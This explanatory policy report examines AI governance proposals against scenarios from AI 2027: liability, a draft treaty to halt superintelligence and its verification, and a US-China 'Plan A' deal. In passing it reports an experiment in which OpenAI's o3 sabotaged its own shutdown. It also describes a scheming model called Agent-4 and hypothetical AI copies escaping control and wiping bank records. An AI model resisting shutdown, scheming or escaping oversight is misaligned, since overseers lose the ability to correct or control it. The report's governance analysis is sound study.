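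This is a real plan for the year, but it leaves open what happens at the end. Marsh sees four ways out of a race. The US could impose its will on China with an AI it controls, or hand control to an AI it can't be sure is aligned. China could see either of these coming and escalate, perhaps to a world war. Or the two countries could make a deal, when there would be many more chips to count and much less trust. So unless the US is willing to dominate China or gamble on handing over control, the race can end peacefully only with an agreement, which would have been easier to check several years earlier. Marsh would rather start preparing for an agreement now.

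The argument about leverage depends on which country is reluctant to make a deal. A larger American lead could persuade a reluctant China to negotiate, but if China already wants a deal and the US doesn't, a larger lead gives the US even less reason to agree. *AI 2027* describes the second situation. China has 10% of the world's compute, against 70% for American companies, and wants an arms control treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats are unsuccessful.

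The lead may also be shorter than a year. OpenBrain's is two months, one-sixth of the minimum that Marsh's plan needs. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, predicts that Chinese companies would follow closely if American ones achieved superintelligence. The US would then keep a monopoly only if its advantage were decisive immediately, and it failed to keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb.

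### Retraining for jobs that AI can also do

In *AI 2027*, the White House responds to public anger with job training and unemployment insurance, then focuses on the AI race with China. Retraining made sense during earlier waves of automation because they created new kinds of work for people to move into.

Suppose an accountant loses her job to AI and enrols in a two-year course to become an electrician. Many other office workers have the same idea, so there may not be enough vacancies. Meanwhile, AI researchers are working on robotics, and the companies that rent out AI labour will want to sell robot electricians as soon as they can build them. In the scenario, the takeoff from automated programming to superintelligence lasts from March to December 2027, less than half the length of her course.

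The accountant might do better in a job where customers want a human being. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that the new jobs after superintelligence will be "very people-centric", but no one knows whether there would be enough of them. Retraining works only if the new job is automated long after the old one. If robotics takes another fifteen years, her course is a good investment. Unemployment insurance pays her whether or not a robot takes the next job too.

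### Objections to the test

Supporters of liability can fairly say that the AI Futures Project tested it against the wrong disaster. If criminals use a public model to shut down hospitals, the courts still function, so the hospitals sue and the developer pays. A developer that expects this will pay for better safeguards beforehand. The group doesn't object to this reply, since it sees debate about which futures are plausible as one of the benefits of writing scenarios. It worries about people who expect a race and misaligned AI but still recommend liability.

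Another reply is that liability is one part of a package, and nobody claims it solves the whole problem. The AI Futures Project accepts this too, and says its method suits "grand plans" best. For a smaller policy, it proposes a different test, in which the writer first works out the future that seems most likely, adds the policy, and accepts that the ending may not change. The writer then looks for a scenario in which the policy does matter, and asks how likely that scenario is and how far the original story had to be twisted "into a pretzel" to get there.

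Strict liability does moderately well on this test. Suppose that in May 2027 a few copies of the earlier Agent-3 get out of control and wipe the records of several banks, causing $20 billion of damage. OpenBrain has to pay, its insurers demand limits on its internal use of AI, and the board is more careful when Agent-4 arrives. This version adds only one event to the story, a large accident that society survives, which isn't far-fetched. But the ending changes only if the board also shuts down Agent-4 while DeepCent is two months behind, and one expensive accident might not persuade it to. Liability therefore looks worthwhile as a response to smaller accidents, but people who are mainly worried about the choice in September need a different policy.

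A reader of the AI Futures Project's post objected to the equilibrium check itself, arguing that leaders such as Donald Trump do not act on their country's incentives. The reader cited tariffs and inconsistent export controls as evidence. If Xi insulted Trump on television over AI, American policy might change a great deal even though American incentives would hardly change.

The group's rule that a writer must explain any departure from equilibrium partly answers this, since the writer can give wounded pride as the explanation. But once pride counts, the check excludes far fewer stories. A sensible precaution is to run the scenario twice, once with a calculating president and once with an impulsive one. The finding about liability holds in both runs because it depends on a company's interests and the slowness of courts. Any plan that needs two presidents to negotiate calmly is much more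 likely to fail.

### The costs of a detailed story

Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to examine but less likely to come true. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, acknowledged this trade-off in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2026). He thought specific hypotheses were still worth working through, even when each one was unlikely.

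People tend to overestimate the likelihood of a scenario they have spent months describing, because the work makes it easy to imagine. Psychologists use the term "simulation heuristic" for the tendency to judge an event more likely when it is easy to imagine. The AI Futures Project considers anchoring on a single story perhaps the biggest risk of its method. It also warns that writers can feel more confident after finishing a scenario while still being confused about the parts it skips. It recommends writing several scenarios with different starting points, preferring policies that work in many of them, and having outsiders review the result.

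Stories also have practical drawbacks. A story follows one path, so the writer can't easily say that the government has a 38% chance of nationalising AI. Readers may argue over details that don't affect the conclusion, and a busy official may prefer a one-page list.

The method also left Marsh, who had worked closely with the group, fully comfortable with only a few specific recommendations for the US government, including a joint committee of Congress on AGI, a registry of AI chips, and equipment that would limit a data centre to running existing models. Marsh remained unsure about export controls on AI chips, one of the main tools for beating China. In a fast takeoff they would deny China a lot of compute, but they also push China to make its own chips and encourage smuggling, which makes a later agreement harder to verify.

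### How closely events have followed *AI 2027*

The liability example carries more weight if a takeoff like the one in *AI 2027* is likely. By early 2026 the scenario looked too fast. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on the quantities it could measure had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, though most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, was 74.5% in mid-2025, against a prediction of 85%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion.

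The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. The group averaged over categories because almost half of its individual predictions concerned compute. A simple average of all the individual predictions gives 75%. At the 65% pace, the takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. When the group allowed for slower growth in training compute and staff, the range became mid-2028 to mid-2030.

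One of the qualitative misses matters for liability. The scenario put OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind it, but the graders thought the real gap between the top American companies was two months at most. So a company that shut down its best system could lose its lead to an American competitor in weeks, whatever China did. An American liability law would at least apply to that competitor too.

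Over 2026 the forecasts moved back towards the scenario. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an AI so good at coding that a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. The group's August update moved its forecasts slightly earlier again.

A much larger revision followed on 10 November. METR, which measures AI capabilities, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put events five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance. All of them now think an AI able to replace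 a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development, and they call for a pause.

This depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for one company. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3. At the bottom of that range, AI's own contribution would be a factor of about 1.2. *AI 2027* has AI speeding up software research by a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026, and it attributes about half of normal progress to software, so its overall speed-up is roughly 1.45. Anthropic could therefore be well ahead of the scenario or somewhat behind it. Lifland and colleagues also say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would overturn their main conclusions. Even if the speed matched, that would not confirm the rest of the scenario, such as Agent-4's willingness to scheme or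 the American refusal to negotiate.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it assumes that everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback. Strict liability fails the first test, because courts would barely have begun to apply a new law by September 2027. If the takeoff comes in the 2030s, courts would have had years to make developers more careful by ruling on ordinary accidents.

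## A treaty to halt superintelligence tested against states that stay outside it

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps running an AI it can't trust, because stopping would give the lead to DeepCent. A treaty could remove that pressure by making both companies stop. In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, published the full text of such a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a halt that could last decades, until people know how to build superintelligence safely.

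Proponents of a treaty to halt superintelligence think a single superintelligence, built anywhere, could cause human extinction, so their treaty would have to meet a much harder standard than arms control usually does. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty generally gets credit for limiting the number of nuclear states, even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all built the bomb. By that harder standard, a superintelligence treaty would fail if even one country built a superintelligence.

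### What the draft requires

The US and China would lead a coalition that aims to include every country. They would be the first two members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus, so either could block a decision. A technical body under a Director-General would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits.

The draft sets three limits on training. The times below assume the chips run at half their peak speed. An H100 is a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia.

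| Training run | Rule for members | Time to reach the limit on 16 H100s | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^22 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | 7 days | 17 minutes |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, on a model that already exists | Prohibited | 73 days | 3 hours |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | 2 years | 28 hours |

The general ban covers training runs that use more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in SB 1047. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can predict how much training produces a dangerous model. People could keep using existing models, and the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

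A training run that needs approval can't start until American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre agree in writing. They check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list.

Members would also have to put any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into a declared facility. The owners could keep the chips and use them remotely. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. The draft would also restrict research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research into better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

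### How inspectors would check the limits

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides verification into checking that declared computing power is used as its owner claims and finding computing power that nobody declared. A violator will exploit whichever check is weaker, so strict monitoring of known data centres achieves little if a large one can stay hidden.

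Suppose a company declares that it uses its 20,000 chips only to answer customers' questions with an old model. Inspectors could require it to connect the chips with slow cables, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than running a finished model. They could also measure the data centre's electricity use and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match.

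The company will not want foreign inspectors to read its code. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, suggests placing a device on the data centre's network that produces a short digital fingerprint of the data passing through it. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the data, but it can later prove that the company hasn't swapped the data for something else. The company then submits the data to a neutral data centre that both countries built and guard. A program there checks the data against the rules, and only the result leaves the building.

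To find undeclared chips, governments would compare sales records with declarations, study satellite images, interview data-centre technicians and protect whistleblowers. Large sites are hard to hide because they need so much power. An H100 chip uses 700 watts, so 100,000 need 70 megawatts before cooling, and the power lines for such a site are visible from space. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect groups of under 100 to be quite difficult to find, yet the treaty's limit is 16. Article V gives members 120 days to find and move every group above the limit, but Scher and colleagues' own timetable allows two years for the smallest ones.

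Harack and colleagues judged that countries could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. Monitoring devices outside the chips might take only several months to develop and install. New security features inside the chips would take years, and a foreign government can't inspect the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

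Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work need the least preparation. Baker and colleagues think these methods could provide some assurance soon, but they think states will probably be able to get around the hardware methods until the technology improves. Harack and colleagues think methods that rely on people are too unreliable to support an agreement on their own. A treaty signed soon would depend heavily on those methods and on inspectors stationed at data centres. If the inspectors couldn't verify what some chips were doing, Article VII would require the owner to switch those chips off.

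The RAND findings also cover only the use of thousands of chips over several months. They give little reason to think that inspectors could enforce a limit of 16.

### A country refuses to join

Suppose a wealthy country with cheap electricity decides not to sign. It doesn't want its training runs to require approval from American and Chinese inspectors, or to join a treaty that the Executive Council could amend without its vote. It also expects to profit from being one of the few countries still developing AI.

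The draft treaty's main incentive for joining is access to chips. Members could buy and run them under supervision, but would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to anyone outside the treaty. A non-member country could still rent chips in member states, where the training limits would apply.

A state outside the treaty would struggle to make its own advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them, and two or three companies dominate the memory that AI chips need. Withholding chips from such a state therefore depends on Taiwan, whose disputed status would make it hard to join the treaty as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation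 Treaty.

The country therefore has to smuggle chips or buy them before the treaty takes effect. It would have plenty of warning while the treaty was being negotiated, and the export ban would not bind anyone until negotiations ended. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China despite American export controls. The holdout needs far fewer, since 10,000 chips, costing roughly $310 million at 2025 prices, could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about four months. Starting from an open-weight model could save it most of the work.

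Smuggling would be harder than it was in 2025, because China would be helping to stop it. A site with 10,000 chips is also large enough for intelligence agencies to find. If the country used only 1,000 chips to avoid attention, the same run would take more than three years.

Once they find the site, members can impose sanctions, ban visas and appeal to the UN Security Council. If these measures fail, Article XII lets any member sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment as a last resort. Other members promise not to retaliate, but the country under attack and any allies it has outside the treaty have made no such promise. Scher and colleagues cite precedents including the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, the airstrikes on Iran in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither country had nuclear weapons. If the holdout had them, members would have to risk a nuclear war to stop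 it, and the treaty could fail because nobody was willing to do so.

Article XII might also frighten countries that have no interest in superintelligence. A member needs only "credible evidence" to act, and the Executive Council reviews the attack afterwards. Since the council works by consensus, the US or China could probably block a finding that its own attack was unjustified.

Without a treaty, the holdout would be far behind American and Chinese companies, and its data centre would hardly matter. If the US and China stopped, Scher and colleagues think the next closest developer could catch up in a couple of years. The treaty would therefore slow the most dangerous projects immediately but make each remaining holdout much more important. Its members would have about two years to bring the holdouts in or cut off their supply of chips.

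### Better algorithms make small training runs dangerous

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. The draft relies on an estimate that the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^24 in about 4.2 years. After about 8.4 years it would take 10^22, and anyone with 16 H100s could train it in a week without asking for approval.

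A limit on computing power therefore can't sustain a halt for decades, so the draft also restricts research. If the restrictions reduced the annual improvement from a factor of 3 to 1.5, the fall from 10^26 to 10^24 would take about eleven years.

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to almost two years of normal progress. Suppose a researcher in a member country discovers a tenfold improvement while using a dozen chips. The treaty gives her a secure way to report it. If she does, the Director-General can lower the limits immediately, but unless the US and China both approve the change, the old limits return after thirty days, even though the discovery still exists. If she posts it online instead, companies and governments outside the treaty can use it too.

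The new limits would also be much harder to enforce. After a tenfold improvement, the limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall from 16 to fewer than two to give the same protection. Even with steady progress at a factor of three a year, the limit would have to fall below a single H100 within three years. Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to ever register individual chips, and they acknowledge that monitoring consumer computers would be morally undesirable and might not be possible.

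Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement can prevent a particular AI capability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to gain more time to build defences, such as protection against AI-assisted attacks. Scher and colleagues support building defences but don't think they would be enough, so in their view the halt has to last until researchers solve the alignment problem.

The treaty's research ban is essential, but it is probably the hardest part to verify. The leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, perhaps a few hundred of whom are critical to building frontier models. Governments could interview them and check where they work. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics. A few people working on a new kind of AI with ordinary computers could escape notice, so the halt could fail without any government breaking its promise.

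AI systems could also do the banned research. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that existing models weren't obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. METR's later estimate that AI was accelerating Anthropic's research is uncertain, but it weakens that assumption. A data centre could obey every limit on training while its models looked for better algorithms. Slow cables wouldn't prevent this, because the models only have to run. Inspectors would need to know what the models were working on, which Scher and colleagues accept would be more invasive. The other option is to switch the chips off, but that would give countries much less reason to join.

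Without the treaty, researchers would probably find better algorithms sooner and have far more chips to run them on. The draft treaty is therefore better than no treaty even if its limits last only a few years, but that may not be enough time to solve alignment.

### A member withdraws

Under Article XV, a member can leave if extraordinary events have endangered its "supreme interests". It must give twelve months' notice and use that time to hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. After it leaves, other members can act against it as they could against any other non-member.

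The US and China could threaten sanctions against a small country that stays outside the treaty, and the country would lose its supply of new chips. This could work if the country has few chips and can't replace them. But sanctions may not be enough, since North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite them.

Suppose instead that a new American president decides the halt demands too great a sacrifice, gives notice of withdrawal and refuses to surrender any chips. China could impose sanctions, restart its own programme or attack American data centres. An attack could start a war between nuclear powers, so China would probably restart its programme and race the US. Great powers do leave arms treaties. For example, the US withdrew in 2019 from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which had no end date, citing Russian violations.

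The notice period offers little protection. With 100,000 H100s, a country could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in under twelve days, and a government willing to keep its chips illegally has no reason to wait a year. Destroying all AI chips and the factories that make them could delay a breakout by a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided against this because they want people to keep benefiting from existing AI, but their draft lets the Executive Council limit chip production so that a departing member has a smaller stockpile.

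They also describe stronger measures that they left out. The US and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips, use chips that stop working unless several countries renew a licence, or move important data centres to third countries. The draft's list of possible verification methods does include remote shutdown by the Executive Council, but a departing superpower could veto its use.

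A switch that either country could use alone would solve that problem, but it would also let one country disable the other's AI services during an unrelated dispute. To prevent abuse, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve enforcement through such devices. If the departing country is one of those parties, it regains its veto. The two governments would have to decide whether they fear a sudden withdrawal more than misuse of the switch.

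If the treaty collapsed after five years, the race would resume, but alignment researchers would have had five more years to work. How much this helped would depend on what they had achieved and how many chips the countries had accumulated in the meantime.

### The costs of the treaty

Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up useful AI capabilities, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to foreign inspectors. It would also end the American lead in AI, which they put at around six months over the nearest Chinese company. Losing that lead matters little if the winner of the race can't control what it builds, but an American official who thinks a brief lead could decide the balance of power will consider the loss serious.

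If the US government took possession of private chips, the Constitution would require it to compensate their owners. AI researchers could lose their jobs, and the authors point to a centre founded in 1994 that kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. The research ban might also face a challenge in American courts. The government sought a similar restriction in 1979, when it tried to stop a magazine from publishing details of the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

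The treaty would also create powers that an authoritarian government could misuse. Officials would track researchers, monitor training and know where almost every large group of AI chips was. They could use the research rules to harass a critic, or deny chips to a company that displeased them. Scher and colleagues propose narrow legal powers, transparency and international oversight as safeguards, but they mainly argue that the current path is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling the first superintelligence.

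That comparison makes sense if superintelligence is close and somebody could control it. If it is decades away, the treaty would introduce the surveillance now to prevent a concentration of power that might not happen for a long time.

### The objection that AI doesn't fit arms control

Scher and colleagues accept that, as of mid-2025, neither the US nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. They suggest starting with smaller steps, such as a joint declaration and secure communication channels between AI officials. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) think such cooperation would mainly help China. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, was published in July by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank.

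They argue that traditional arms control counts weapons and caps their number, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, and an inspector would see no change in the inventory. They conclude that inspections and ceilings can't work for computing time, model weights or engineering talent. (They disclose that Claude 4.7, an AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument.)

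The difficulty of telling harmful uses of AI from harmless ones is a strong objection to a treaty that bans harmful uses. The draft treaty mostly avoids this objection by allowing existing models and limiting the training of new ones. An inspector can see that 10,000 chips are training a model without knowing whether it will write briefs or phishing emails, and governments can count chips much as they count missiles. The objection is stronger against the research ban, since an algorithm can fit on a memory stick, and against any future attempt to control what existing models do.

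Dodge and Hochberg also argue that China would sign and then cheat, while American courts would force American companies to comply. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on arms control. Under the draft, both countries would run their own intelligence operations and receive everything the technical body learns, so the treaty doesn't rely on trust. Secret cheating by a member is still a serious danger.

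Evidence on smuggling is also relevant to states outside the treaty. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying about the destination of servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips. A Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg take this as a sign that no government could enforce an AI treaty.

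But they want the US and its allies to deny China chips, cloud access and manufacturing equipment, and to control chips already in circulation. That policy needs much of the same tracking as the treaty, without China's help, but it can still work if more chips leak. If China obtains 50,000 smuggled chips, American controls have still slowed it down, whereas the same number in a data centre in a state outside the treaty could end the halt.

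The deeper disagreement is over what the worst case is. Dodge and Hochberg think it is China having better AI than America, so they want the US to go as fast as possible. They also report an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it wasn't told to allow the shutdown, and in seven of 100 when it was. They consider such behaviour a reason to control the spread of advanced AI, but they don't explain what the US should do if it can't shut down its own model.

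## The "Plan A" deal between the US and China tested against secret cheating

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would stop the training of more capable AI, for decades if necessary. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed a deal, called Plan A, under which the US and China would keep improving AI, but more slowly and under each other's inspection. The group's scenario *AI 2040* follows the deal year by year. Its six authors expect superintelligence in about 2030 if neither government acts, and in the scenario the deal delays it to 2040.

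### What the deal would do

In the scenario, AI dominates the 2028 American presidential election, and the next president offers China a deal. The two governments take joint control of new chips by placing inspectors at the few companies that design and make them. They trace existing chips through sales records and electricity use, and each government then moves its chips to data centres that the other can monitor. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, says in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop.

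After a temporary shutdown, both countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capability at the same pace. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek still train the models. In the mid-2030s they pause once AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts, and use those systems to work on alignment. The plan relies on secure data centres and constant monitoring to contain these systems until people can trust them. Around 2040, governments give AI systems the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows.

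Companies have to publish their algorithms but not their models' weights. The AI Futures Project expects this rule to slow the search for better algorithms, because a company that can't keep a discovery to itself has less reason to pay for it. Most progress would then come from adding chips, which inspectors can count. The extra computing power also makes everyone rich, and the US pays each citizen a dividend that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035.

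The scenario assumes that the US makes only good decisions, while every other actor follows its own interests, even if that means thwarting the US. This makes it possible to examine whether a wise American policy would survive a selfish rival, but it leaves untested what would happen if the US cheated.

In a discussion hosted by the AI Futures Project, one reader complained that the rule had been applied to "China" as if it were one person. A deal that made ordinary Chinese people much richer could weaken Xi Jinping and his inner circle, who would decide whether to sign it. Another participant replied that without a deal, these leaders would lose the race to the US and might lose their power or their lives. But the same participant thought the Chinese government saw AI as merely an important economic and military technology. Leaders who see it that way would not feel this pressure to sign.

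### A hidden Chinese project

In the worst case tested, China signs the deal and cheats as much as it can. It hides some of its chips before the inspectors arrive and uses them to build a superintelligence in secret.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. In the scenario's cheating branch, China hides computing capacity equal to about 500,000 H100 chips. That is about 0.25% of the world's capacity at the start of 2029, which is about 200 million H100-equivalents. About half of the world's capacity is used for AI research, and the hidden project's capacity equals about 0.5% of that half.

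The missing 1.5% is six times as large as 1 in 400, but the two figures are shares of different totals. Alexander applies the 1.5% to China's own chips. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, an essay by the researcher Tom Davidson, puts China's share of the world's computing power before the deal at 8%, against 80% for the US. China would therefore own about 16 million of the 200 million chips, and 1.5% of that is 240,000, about half of what the scenario assumes. Growth in the world's stock before the deal takes full effect in 2030 could explain the difference. If the stock doubled, 1.5% of China's chips would be 480,000. In a much worse case, inspectors would miss 1.5% of all the chips in the world and China would have every one of them, a total of 3 million.

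Alexander says the hidden project would need more than a decade. One reader calculated from the scenario that its AI would match the best human experts in about 2043 and reach superintelligence in about 2044. The reader found this baffling, because the deal stops everyone roughly a year short of superintelligence, and China would only have to finish that year's work. A co-author replied that progress depends heavily on computing power, and the project has very little.

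China would also have to keep the project secret the whole time. Scher and colleagues thought intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s, and China would need fifty sites of that size. The author who answered the reader thought the US would very likely detect a project this large. The authors expect lie detectors and better monitoring to remove most of the remaining doubt by 2040, but one author puts the chance of reliable lie detectors under the deal at only about two-thirds.

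If everything goes to plan, the US and China have AI they can trust three or four years before the hidden project succeeds. The delay is valuable even if China wins, because without a deal someone builds superintelligence in about 2030. But if the alignment research took five years longer than planned, the hidden project could finish first.

### How leaked algorithms change the result

The hidden project can't get many more chips, but it can take better algorithms from the research the deal forces everyone to publish. The authors accept this, and it is one of their main reasons for wanting progress to come from chips instead of algorithms.

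A rough calculation, much simpler than the authors' own model, shows how much depends on this. A project with 1 in 200 of the computing power used for AI research needs algorithms 200 times as efficient to compensate. Scher and colleagues used an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. The table shows how long the project would take to catch up at that rate and slower ones, counting only improvements that it can obtain and that work on few chips. The last column applies the same detection rate to the US. With 80% of the world's chips, the US could hide 2.4 million H100-equivalents, or about 1 in 42 of those used for research.

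| Yearly gain in efficiency | China, 500,000 hidden | US, 2.4 million hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5 years | 3 years |
| 1.73 times (half that pace) | 10 years | 7 years |
| 1.5 times | 13 years | 9 years |
| 1.2 times | 29 years | 20 years |

If research continues at its current pace and the secret project can use all the improvements, it catches up in 2035, before the trusted AI is ready. Catching up takes more than a decade only if regulators slow the research sharply or the project can't use most of the improvements. One participant thought about 90% of progress in algorithms works only at large scale, which would help the deal enormously. The hidden chips will also wear out. Another participant thought most would fail after about five years of use, and China would struggle to replace them while inspectors watched the factories.

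An American project would catch up sooner in every row. With a yearly gain of 1.5 times, it would need nine years and could succeed in 2039. The scenario's rules exclude this case, but Chinese leaders would consider it when deciding whether to sign.

Publication alone probably won't slow research enough. Romeo Dean, a co-author, conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown must come from regulation, because the chance to publish also attracts researchers. Another critic doubted that regulators could achieve this and wrote a short scenario to show why. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about making its model more pleasant to use. Academics notice that the model also seems smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff, fifty of whom joined out of concern that an ocean data centre would harm fish, and it is busy with complaints about other countries' models. By the time it makes progress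 with its Indian counterpart, two American companies have probably copied the technique. A month later, tests suggest that the technique makes models more inclined to scheme. The president then has to persuade other leaders to give up something that everyone is already using.

The critic concluded that such regulation could slow progress by a factor of two at most. In the table, a factor of two gives the Chinese project about ten years, and it would finish at almost the same time as the official programme. Good AI assistants could make the regulators faster, as the critic acknowledged, but they would have to make up for the time taken by a lot of diplomacy.

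One reader proposed secrecy instead, making it a serious crime to spread advanced AI research and stationing Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another pointed out that both governments would then learn of any extremely efficient algorithm, and each could run it without telling the other. Secrecy would keep the algorithm from small groups and foreign companies, but not from the two governments, which are best able to hide a large number of chips.

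### The threat to destroy data centres

Each country also gives the other the means to destroy its computing capacity. The US puts almost all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese forces, and China puts its own in Canada. The chips stop working unless they regularly receive an encrypted message from the other country. If China finds that the US has broken the deal, it stops sending the messages and destroys the data centres. The US can do the same to China. The plan calls this mutually assured compute destruction. It resembles an earlier proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang for states to deter one another's dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them.

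The threat gives China a reason not to start a secret project, because China could lose its whole declared industry if the project were discovered. Davidson reports that China's share of the world's computing power rises from 8% to 20% by 2040 under the deal, so that industry would be very valuable. Each country also keeps some chips in storage, in proportion to what it owned before the deal. After an exchange of strikes, the US would have ten times as much computing power as China, up from less than twice as much before the strikes.

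The data centre locations sound implausible. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes a critic who can't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in their country, which was chosen because the US could easily attack it. Mowshowitz thinks they would accept if paid enough. Another reader estimated that Mongolia's entire grid could power only a couple of very large training runs. One of the plan's authors replied that builders would build new power stations along with the data centres.

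### The deal makes a breakdown more dangerous

Davidson's main worry is that the computing power built up during the deal would make AI progress much faster if the deal failed. The deal holds software just short of a runaway acceleration, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster, but the number of chips keeps growing. Total computing power rises about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Davidson uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times the computing power makes the acceleration about five times as fast. If the deal broke down in 2033, the acceleration would therefore be about 25 times as fast as after a breakdown in 2030, and in 2040 it would be about 600 times as fast. Progress that would have taken a year after a 2030 breakdown would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

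Publishing algorithms makes this worse, because companies have to publish even the ones that the joint authority considers too dangerous to use. A government that breaks the deal can then start using them all at once.

A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that some steps take time however many chips are available. For example, an experiment that takes a week can't give a result on the first day. This makes the 600-fold figure hard to believe, but Davidson's argument doesn't depend on it. Even if progress were only five times as fast, a year's worth would take about ten weeks, and in that time the other government would have to notice the violation, confirm it and decide whether to destroy most of its rival's industry.

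So the deal depends on the threat of destruction, and Davidson sees three ways it could fail. The other side might detect the violation too late, especially if the cheater uses millions of expert-level AI systems to look for holes in the monitoring. It might be unable to act in time, because the cheater has disabled the shutdown mechanism in its chips or flown in troops to defend the data centres. Or it might decide not to act.

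Davidson considers the last of these the most likely. Suppose the US cheats and China finds out. If China destroys the American data centres, the US destroys China's in return. China would also have to destroy the American factories and robots, or the US could quickly rebuild. Both countries would lose most of their physical economies. China wouldn't improve its position in the race, because the Americans could copy their best model out of the data centres before the attack, and they would have more chips in storage. The fear of retaliation would therefore stop China from punishing the violation, just as it stops countries from attacking in nuclear deterrence.

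China would still strike if it believed an uncontrolled American superintelligence was likely to kill everyone. The two governments would need to believe this to sign the deal, but Davidson doubts the belief would last through several changes of president. A few days of hesitation could be enough for the cheater to win. He suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the strike without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy.

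One reader who replied to Forethought dismissed the deal as hopeless, given the long history of failed international coordination. Another thought good enough monitoring would solve most of these problems. Monitoring would help detect cheating, but it can't make a government willing to wreck its own economy.

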